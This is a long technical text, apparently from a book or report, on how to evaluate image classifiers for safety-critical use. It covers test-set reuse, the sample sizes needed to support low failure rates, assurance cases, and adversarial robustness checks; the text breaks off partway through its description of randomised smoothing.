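Researchers had tested their models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years, so many suspected that the published scores were too high. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original instructions for selecting and labelling them.

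Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. There are three possible causes, which Recht and colleagues separate in a formula:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is a model's error rate on the old test set, and L_D is its error rate over all images that the old selection process could have produced. L_S′ and L_D′ are the corresponding error rates for the new test set and its selection process. The difference between L_S and L_D comes from overfitting to the old test images, the difference between L_D and L_D′ comes from the change in selection process, and the difference between L_D′ and L_S′ comes from chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about 1 percentage point at most.

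Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test images than older models did. If overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost more, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell by 12.5 points on ImageNet, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell by 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each point of progress on the old ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones (1.7 on CIFAR-10). The results do not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

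Recht and colleagues suggest that years of reuse did so little damage because the models may be too similar to exploit chance features of a test set. The networks did share many of their errors on CIFAR-10. In the example with 100 versions, the bias was so large because the versions made independent errors. It is risky to assume the same protection for a company's test set, particularly if the set is small or if developers study the individual images their model got wrong.

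The main cause therefore seems to be that the new images were harder. For ImageNet, crowd workers had judged whether each image showed the object in question, and Recht and colleagues used the share who said yes to select new images in three ways:

| ImageNet test set | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | – |
| New, matched to the original shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
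| New, only images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| New, images with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three new sets contain correctly labelled images from the same website, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them. The results above come from the matched set, which is the fairest comparison. Recht and colleagues conclude that the models perform poorly on images that are only slightly harder than the old ones.

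*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a different explanation, that the matching itself was biased. It uses the analogy of two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads each time. Their results match those of the rigged coins, but another ten flips would reveal the difference. Likewise, only about ten workers had judged each image. Most images in the unfiltered pool were worse than those in ImageNet, so an image from the pool with a high share had often received it by chance.

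In their simplified model, the matched set behaves like a mixture of ImageNet and the unfiltered pool. With n judgements per image, the pool's share of the mixture is

(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where α and β describe how the quality of the images in the pool varies. With α = β = 2, their illustrative values, the share is 29% for ten judgements and 9% for forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. On average, 80.7% of workers accepted the label of a new image, against 85.2% for an original one, although the first measurement had put the new images slightly ahead. After correcting for this bias, they estimate that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remain unexplained, give or take 1.5. If they are right, the models are less fragile than Recht and colleagues thought, since most of the drop came from images that people also found less clear. Under both explanations,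 the drop is due more to the choice of images than to overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues add that replication studies up to then had generally found lower scores on the new test sets but as much progress from model to model as on the old ones.

The stable rankings are not very reassuring for safety, because a ranking helps developers choose a model but a safety argument depends on the error rate itself. The error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, even though experts had tried to copy the original test set as closely as possible. A car maker that moves from one city's images to another's changes the data far more than they did.

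### Representative samples and challenge sets

A representative sample contains cases in the proportions in which they occur in use, and is used to estimate a failure rate. A challenge set is used to find faults, and contains cases that somebody chose because they are hard, such as a half-hidden sign in fog.

A representative sample is bad at finding rare faults because it contains few or no examples of rare conditions. It can also allow the same shortcut as the training data. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. Held-out photographs from the same source also had the tag, so the model did remarkably well in the test. Matched images with different backgrounds can expose such faults, and the National Academies also want the verification team to design misleading inputs.

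A team cannot estimate a model's failure rate from a challenge set. If the team collects 500 images that its model got wrong, the model's error rate on them is 100% by definition. A second model that gets 60% of them wrong may be better, or it may have other weaknesses that the team did not look for. The comparison is only fair if the team chose the images without using either model.

Weighting the results by how often each condition occurs corrects for a test set with too many snowy signs, but the images within each condition still have to be typical. Suppose 5% of signs are in fog and a model misses 4% of those, so fog adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate. If the team tests the 200 hardest fog images it can find and the model misses 40% of them, the weighted figure is 2 points, which is ten times too high.

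Sometimes a representative sample is impossible. A car should detect kinds of object that were not in its training data, and the National Academies suggest testing this with kinds that the developers held back from training. The result is valid only if the held-back objects resemble the unknown ones the car will encounter later, and nobody can check that before release.

With both types of test, it is useful to report results separately for each condition. The National Academies ask for an error rate in each scenario, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, because the acceptable rate depends on the possible harm. Studer and colleagues recommend separate results for each class and period of time, since an average can hide a weakness.

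Developers should choose the scenarios before they see the results. If a model has an error rate of 2% everywhere and a team tests it in 50 scenarios with 200 images each, about one scenario will show an error rate of 4.5% or more by chance. A bad result in one scenario is therefore a reason to collect more images of it and check whether the weakness is real. Mistaking a chance good result for a real strength is more dangerous, and a team that looks through many possible groupings after the test can nearly always find one in which the model does well.

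### Splitting, locking and recording

Developers should split the data by source, choosing the source based on what they want to claim about the model. Kapoor and Narayanan's rule is that related data points may appear in both the training and test sets only if they will be related in the same way when the model is used.

| Claim | How to split the data |
|---|---|
| The model recognises signs that it has never seen, in the same cities | All images of one sign stay on the same side |
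| It works in new cities | All images from one city stay on the same side |
| It works for new patients | All scans of one patient stay on the same side |
| It predicts next year's failures | All test data is later than the training data |
| It works on further scans of patients it already knows | Earlier scans for training, later scans of the same patients for testing |

Even when the training and test data come from different cities, a good test result does not prove that the model works in every new city. Checking that requires tests in new places. The training and test data may also be connected in ways nobody knows about, for example because the same worker labelled images from several cities.

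The rest of the procedure follows from the faults described above:

1. Split the data before any preprocessing, and search both sides for duplicates.
2. Work out every preprocessing step on the training set alone. If developers rescale brightness, for example, they should apply the training set's average to the test images.
3. Have a separate team collect the test data with its own methods. Studer and colleagues recommend this even though their guide is not meant for safety-critical systems.
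4. Lock the test set away until the final evaluation. Studer and colleagues advise against giving it to any partner company.
5. Write down the scenarios and the limits that the model has to meet before the test.
6. Record every use of the test set, including the version of the model and exactly what the developers learned from the result.

The record matters most when the model fails, because the developers will want to improve the model and test it again. Whether they can reuse the test set depends on how much they have learned about it. Dwork and colleagues analyse this for a second method, SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers. Its guarantee depends on how many different sequences of answers the developers could have received.

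If developers are told only that a version failed, they may keep submitting new versions until one passes. The only feedback they have before each attempt is that every earlier version failed, so the test set has hardly influenced their choices. If an unsafe model has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five unsafe versions passes is at most 5%. An assessor can allow for this by making the test stricter from the start. This calculation no longer applies if the developers have also seen which images the model got wrong. Those images are then useful for training, and the next version needs a new test set.

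## How much testing does a claim of a low failure rate need?

The lower the failure rate developers want to claim, the more test cases they need. With a good test set, a few thousand images can support a claim that a model misses at most 1 stop sign in 500. A claim of 1 in 100,000 takes several hundred thousand images, and a claim about deaths per mile of driving takes hundreds of millions of miles. Wrong labels, similar images and use outside the application scope increase these numbers.

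### Tests without failures

The simplest test is one that the model has to pass without any failures. If its true failure rate is p and the test cases are independent of each other, the chance that it gets all n cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test should be long enough that a model with a failure rate at the target or above would rarely pass. For a confidence level C, such a model's chance of passing may be at most 1 − C:

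(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Solving for n gives the length of the shortest test:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Target failure rate | Cases at 95% confidence | Cases at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (most lenient limit for SIL 1) | 29 | 88 |
| 0.002 | about 1,500 | about 4,600 |
| 0.00001 (strictest limit for SIL 4) | about 300,000 | about 921,000 |

For small p, n is roughly 3/p at 95% confidence and 9.2/p at 99.99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% therefore takes about three times as many cases, while a target failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

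A confidence level of 99.99% means that a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.002 would pass such a test only once in 10,000 attempts. It does not mean that the tested model has a 99.99% chance of meeting the target.

A test that allows no failures also rejects most good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.001, half the permitted rate, has only a 1% chance of getting all 4,600 images right. A longer test that allows some failures rejects bad models just as reliably and passes many more good ones.

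### A stop-sign recogniser with 100,000 test images

Kläs and colleagues work through such a test for their stop-sign recogniser. They want 99.99% confidence that the model reports "no stop sign" without a warning for at most 0.002 of stop signs. The test counts only images with a stop sign, because false alarms are not safety-related here. With 100,000 such images, the model must miss fewer than 149 to pass. A model exactly at the target would miss 200 on average, so it is unlikely to pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.001 would miss about 100 and almost certainly pass.

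This calculation assumes that the car never leaves its application scope, public streets in Germany. Kläs and colleagues then suppose that 0.0005 of uses are outside it. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they assume that the model always fails there. That uses up a quarter of the permitted failures, so the test has to show a failure rate of at most 0.0015 instead of 0.002.

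The estimated rate of out-of-scope use, 0.0005, comes from fleet data and expert judgement. This rate rises over time as streets and signs change, so the claim holds only for a limited time. Once the rate reaches 0.002, even a model that recognised every stop sign in Germany could not meet the target by this calculation.

### Credit for warnings

Runtime detection, which marks doubtful outputs while the car is driving, makes the target easier to meet because a miss with a warning does not count against it. In the example, the detector catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. Because this figure also comes from a sample, Kläs and colleagues use only its lower bound, about 30% at 99.99% confidence. Developers then have to show in testing that the failure rate is at most 0.0021.

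The example is slightly inconsistent, because a model with 200 misses in 100,000 images would not pass even this relaxed test. Its developers would have to measure the detector on fewer failures, which would lower the guaranteed share to about 29%. More seriously, the calculation ignores false warnings. A detector that marked every output as doubtful would catch 100% of the failures, but the car would slow down all the time. Developers therefore need a separate limit on false warnings.

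It can also be hard to tell which warnings were needless. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's plan. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, this does not prove that the braking was necessary. Finding out requires using the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

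The system can also detect some out-of-scope use. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of this use occurs abroad and that GPS detects 99% of that half, so the system detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use. This relaxes the limit to 0.0025. They also recommend general detectors for unfamiliar images, but would leave them out of the calculation because measuring how well they work would require a representative sample of unfamiliar images, which nobody has. The check in SMIRK that proved unreliable at close range supports their caution.

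### The cost of wrong labels

Suppose 1 stop sign in 1,000 is mislabeled. In the worst case, each wrong label hides a miss, so the true failure rate could be 0.001 higher than the measured one. This lowers the limit in the basic test from 149 misses to 64.

| What the calculation includes | Highest failure rate the test may leave possible | Misses allowed | The same with label faults | Misses allowed |
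|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| Also out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Also detection of failures | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| Also detection of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

Kläs and colleagues give the rates and the figures 149 and 64. The other numbers of misses are approximate and follow from the same binomial calculation.

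The assumption about labels is deliberately pessimistic, because the model would get most of the affected images right if the faults were random. But developers seldom know which kind of fault they have, and the table shows what they would gain by finding out. Halving the label faults in the test set, without changing the model, would raise the number of misses allowed in the basic test from 64 to 106.

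### Two corrections to the calculation

Let p be the failure rate within the scope, o the probability of out-of-scope use, and d and e the shares of failures and of out-of-scope use that the system detects. The probability of an undetected failure is then at most

p(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − e)

Kläs and colleagues instead use

p(1 − o − d) + o(1 − e)

Multiplying out the first formula shows that their formula gives a result that is too low by p · o · d, because they credit the detector with catching in-scope failures as if the car were always within its scope. In the example, the difference is 0.002 × 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0000003, which is negligible, but the error is on the unsafe side and grows with o and d. If o were 10% and d were 90%, the first term of their formula would be zero, as if there were no failures within the scope.

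The confidence level also needs correcting, because the final result is valid only if all its bounds hold at once. With four bounds at 99.99% each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.04%, so the joint confidence may be only 99.96%. With four bounds at the more ordinary level of 95%, it may be only 80%. To keep the joint confidence at 99.99%, developers can require 99.9975% for each bound, which would lower the limit of 149 misses only to about 144. The figures for out-of-scope use are harder to correct because they depend partly on expert judgement, and no formula guarantees that experts are right 99.99% of the time.

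### Twenty images of the same sign

All these calculations treat the 100,000 images as independent. If they come from video, there may be 20 frames of each sign, and a model that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in others. The usual correction for groups of m images is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between failures on two images of the same sign. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 100,000 frames are worth 100,000 / 10.5, or about 9,500 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would be worth 5,000, which is the number of different signs.

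With about 9,500 independent images, a model may miss only 4 to meet the same target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. The permitted miss rate in the test falls from about 0.15% to about 0.04%. A team that ignored the correlation could approve a model that should have failed. Extra frames of the same signs add little, so the team needs to collect more signs. The correction accounts only for correlation between frames of the same sign, but a model may also miss several different signs in the same snowstorm.

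Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A system may stay for a while in conditions that it handles badly, a first failure may corrupt its internal state, or its surroundings may become steadily more difficult. They also found cases in which a test with no failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few. This may be because a perfect record fits both a reliable system and an unreliable one whose failures come in long runs that have not started yet, while a few isolated failures make long runs less plausible.

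### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long this kind of testing would take for aircraft software (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. If the software processes ten inputs a second, the requirement allows a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

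Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the improvement seen during debugging. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

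The other way is redundancy. Suppose that three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and that the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. This happens on about 3 inputs in a trillion if the failures are independent, but nobody can assume that they are. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that failures of the whole system are.

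The same argument applies to a second neural network that checks the first. Different training data may make joint failures less common, but multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and both networks may fail more often in snow.

Systems that rarely have to act and that developers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that gets one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Data-driven models share part of this advantage, since a computer can process a million recorded images much faster than a car can record them. But people still have to collect and label the images. In one of the studies on label faults, labelling a doubtful pedestrian took two minutes. At two minutes per image, labelling 921,000 images would take almost 31,000 hours.

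### Miles without a fatality

The best-known calculation for self-driving cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and 95% confidence, the formula for a test without failures gives 275 million miles. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far, and 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

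This would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), from a mailing-list discussion of the report, suggests counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are more common, so about 1 million miles would be enough, which a hundred cars could drive in a year. Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. Counting crashes works if driverless cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. If they had fewer scrapes in car parks but more collisions at full speed, the crash rate would look good while the death rate rose.

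### Adding evidence from before the test

The formula for n does not use what engineers know about a system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which states how probable each possible failure rate was before the test, and few engineers could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements from them and then assumes the worst distribution compatible with those statements.

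Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to the RAND figures. Engineers state their prior confidence θ that the car meets a design goal ε, which in the example is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. If the car has no fatal accident in n miles, the worst distribution has only two possible values. The rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise it is just above the limit p that the engineers want to claim. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after the test is

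θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to C and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

With 90% prior confidence, the cars need 69 million miles without a fatality to support the claim that they are as safe as human drivers, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10% prior confidence, they need 476 million, which is more than RAND's. (The two results are not quite comparable, because C is now the probability that the claim is true, given the prior assumptions.)

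By the theorem in the paper, a fatality during testing raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The engineers in the example have also said that the true rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines can fail in any car. After a fatality, the worst-case assumption is that a car that meets the goal would have a rate close to this limit. A fatality would then be nearly impossible for such a car, so observing one is strong evidence that the tested car does not meet the goal.

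Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much old test miles count towards testing a new version of the software. If the new version is certain to be no worse, all 69 million miles carry over. At 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. Developers who retrain a model regularly therefore have a strong reason to look for evidence that each update is no worse than the last version.

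The method can also give more confidence in a monitor when developers record the same history in less detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that has failed once after a long run without failures. If the log does not show whether this was a false alarm or a missed danger, a finite number of further successes restores the earlier confidence. Recording the type of failure can make confidence fall to zero permanently. This happens when engineers have set a lower limit only for the total failure rate, because the most pessimistic assumption is then that a good monitor would never fail in this way. Engineers can avoid this if they have evidence for a separate lower limit on the rate of each type of failure.

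Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the testing needed only to the extent that the prior evidence can be trusted. Before the road test, someone has to be 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues think that a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, might justify such confidence. It is hard to see what would justify it for a neural network working alone, since nobody has measured how much careful development reduces failures.

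### From a failure rate to an assurance case

A statistical bound depends on claims that the test cannot prove, such as that the images are representative. An assurance case sets out these claims and the evidence for each. Kläs and colleagues use two separate arguments to support the main claim that the model is safe enough.

The argument that the model meets its quantitative target starts with where that target comes from. Engineers might require that a technology does not noticeably raise the lowest natural death rate of any age group, or that it causes less harm than the human drivers it replaces. They then work out what share of the permitted risk the model may contribute. The claims about the test result, out-of-scope use, the two kinds of detection and the quality of the data sit below this in the argument.

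The other argument is that the developers have reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They have to take every further safety measure unless its cost is out of proportion to its benefit. Careful data collection and training are part of this argument.

Each argument makes up for a weakness in the other. A quantitative target can be too easy to meet. For example, if a new system warns a machine operator of a small risk that people have always accepted, even an unreliable warning is better than none, so the permitted failure rate may be high. Developers could then meet the target and stop, even though a cheap change would make the system much better. The ALARP argument would require them to make that change. On the other hand, developers may have done everything practicable and still have a model that is too dangerous, and comparing it with the quantitative target would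 reveal this.

Label faults matter to both arguments. Even after developers have corrected as many labels as is practicable, the quantitative argument has to account for the remaining faults, because in the experience of Kläs and colleagues, making label faults negligible usually takes far more effort than is reasonable.

Assurance cases also help when several companies build a system. Adler and Klaes propose that each supplier write one for its own component and list the assumptions it depends on. For example, an infrared camera that detects workers relies on their body heat being visible through their clothes. Because the supplier lists this assumption, the factory that installs the camera knows it has to restrict what workers wear.

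### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT and a prominent critic of assurance cases, objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) also cites the Nimrod as an example of the confirmation bias that can arise when people concentrate on proving a claim.

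The objection also applies to the stop-sign calculation. A team that wants to reach 0.002 can choose a slightly lower estimate for out-of-scope use or a more favorable one for label faults, and every step of the argument will still look sound. Reviewers may also be less suspicious of a number with four decimal places.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that reviewers should actively search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds in *Safety case templates for autonomous systems*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a field trial in which the model missed 3 of 100 signs. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if the test images came from the same streets as the training images, the low failure rate may still be correct, but the test is weaker evidence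 for it. Reviewers can also write a counter-case that tries to show that the system is unsafe. The developers must answer each defeater with new evidence or change the claim, and the document records both the defeater and their response.

This is a reasonable answer if the reviewers are independent and have time to look. If the developers write the defeaters, they may choose ones they can easily answer. To test whether a language model could help find defeaters, Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN and one for the battery of a small drone. Analysts had found 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully reproduced more than half, partly reproduced more than a third and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible new defeaters for the drone, including that it might use up its battery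 avoiding birds.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But the comparison was with defeaters that people had already found, so it does not show how many dangers both the people and the model missed. The model did particularly poorly on defeaters that question an unstated assumption. At CERN, the analysts had asked whether the protection system was monitoring the right signal, while the model's output assumed that it was. The stop-sign calculation also assumes, without stating it, that 100,000 images are 100,000 independent tests.

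## What do robustness checks establish?

A robustness check changes a single image in a specified way and tests whether the model's output stays correct, whereas a statistical test estimates how often the model fails on typical images. Depending on the method, a robustness check can expose a failure, estimate how common failures are, or prove that there are none within a stated range of changes. Most of these proofs cover changes much smaller than those caused by fog, snow or a dirty lens.

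### Local robustness

Let f be the model, x an image and y the right answer. The model is locally robust at x with radius ε if

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change. Researchers usually measure it by the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the largest change to any single value in the image. With ε = 8/255, each red, green and blue value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3%. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. Researchers call the set of permitted images an ε-ball.

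Some definitions of robustness only require the output to stay the same. A model that misses a snow-covered sign in every version of the image would satisfy them.

Local robustness is a property of a model at one image. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images at which it is locally robust, and it has the same statistical limits as any other test result. If engineers prove robustness at all of 1,500 independent images of stop signs, they can claim with 95% confidence that the model is robust for at least 99.8% of such images, provided the sample is representative.

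| Check | What engineers do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Natural perturbations | Add fog, blur or noise to test images and count the errors | An estimated error rate for these changes at these strengths |
| Worst-case search | Run an algorithm that looks for the most harmful change within ε | This algorithm found no failure, but a better one might |
| Statistical certificate | Classify thousands of noisy copies of an image | No change within a calculated radius alters the output, with a small chance that the certificate is wrong |
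| Formal verification | Calculate what outputs are possible within ε | No change within ε causes a wrong output, provided the verification software is correct |

A wrong output is conclusive evidence that the model is not robust, whichever method finds it. But if engineers fail to obtain a certificate or a proof, the model may still be robust, because the method may be too weak to show it.

### Fog, blur and noise

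*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test with natural perturbations. The test applies 15 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, to ImageNet images at five strengths each. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of the ordinary images correctly but only about 40% of the corrupted ones.

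The official score divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early network, and averages the ratios. ResNet-50 scores about 77%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. The score is useful for comparing models but not as a failure rate, because it is relative to an old network and because the five strengths of fog don't occur in equal proportions on real roads.

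A more basic question is whether success with artificial changes carries over to real ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models with a higher ordinary accuracy usually do better under a shift too, so the researchers removed this effect first. They fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy under a shift from ordinary accuracy, and defined effective robustness as

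ρ = accuracy under the shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

Suppose models with an ordinary accuracy of 75% usually reach 63% on newly collected photographs. A model that reaches 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points, because it scores 2 points higher than its ordinary accuracy would predict. By this measure, robustness to artificial changes transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. Most training methods meant to improve robustness did not help with natural shifts. Larger and more varied training data sometimes helped, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

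Newer work is a little more favourable to artificial tests. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that results on artificial blur predicted results on photographs with real blur well, and that some artificial alterations of the training images helped with real shifts, though no method helped with all of them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that altering training images helps mainly when the alterations resemble the corruptions in the test. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, is unusually robust to natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributes this mainly to its varied training data.

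A test with artificial fog is therefore evidence about fog of that kind and says little about snow.

### Searching for the worst case

A fog filter alters pixels without regard to the model, whereas a worst-case search uses the model to find the most harmful change within a size limit ε. That change can do far more damage than a random one of the same size.

A very simple model might multiply each of the 150,528 values in an image (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) by a weight of +w or −w and add up the results. If every value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by √150,528 · εw ≈ 388εw. If every change instead pushes the sum in the same direction, the sum moves by 150,528εw, which is 388 times as much. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are close enough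 to linear for the same effect to occur.

Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network and δ for the change to the image. The inner part searches for the change that raises the loss ℓ most, usually in several small steps. The outer part then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed image. With ten search steps per image, training takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

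Many other defences looked good in their first tests and failed later. Most searches follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Some defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, so searches missed harmful changes that still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found this effect in seven. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly by adapting their searches to each defence. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless somebody has tried hard to adapt it to the model.

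### RobustBench and the cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces this problem by testing all models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four searches. The result is still an upper limit on robust accuracy, since another search might find more failures.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The last column below gives the average drop in ordinary accuracy where the paper has a figure for exactly the same network design without adversarial training.

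| Images and permitted change | Models | Average accuracy, unchanged images | Average accuracy under AutoAttack | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points (30 models) |

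In 2025, the National Academies noted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had not risen much above 70%. The best model in Bunzel's data reaches 75.3% at a perturbation size of 8/255, although *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks another network of the same design first. Under either ranking, a change that most people would barely notice defeats the best models on about a quarter of these very small images.

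Robust models are less accurate on unchanged images, and the gap is easy to underestimate because papers on these models seldom report an ordinary model's accuracy. The best robust model classifies 93.6% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary model in the comparison classifies 99.5% correctly. The robust model therefore makes about 13 times as many errors on these images.

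Whether this is worth it depends on how often someone does interfere. Suppose the ordinary model always fails on a maliciously altered image. If a share q of all images is altered in this way, the two models have equal error rates when

0.5%(1 − q) + 100%q = 6.4%(1 − q) + 24.7%q

This gives q ≈ 7%, so the robust model makes fewer errors only if more than about 1 image in 14 is under attack. That could be true for a filter for malicious files, but is very unlikely for a car camera. The robust model is the better choice at lower attack rates if errors during an attack are much more harmful than others, or if developers lose less ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the smallest loss against the best ordinary model is 4.3 points, for a hybrid that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

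Worst-case testing is also slow, since the search for one harmful image takes dozens of passes through the network. For this reason, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and a reduced set of searches, and its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard.

### Certificates from random noise

A certificate gives a guarantee that does not depend on the skill of the searcher. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It works as follows:

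1. Make many copies of the image and add normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Classify all the copies and output the most frequent class.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p on the probability of that class.
4. If p is above ½, no change with a Euclidean size below R can alter the output, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

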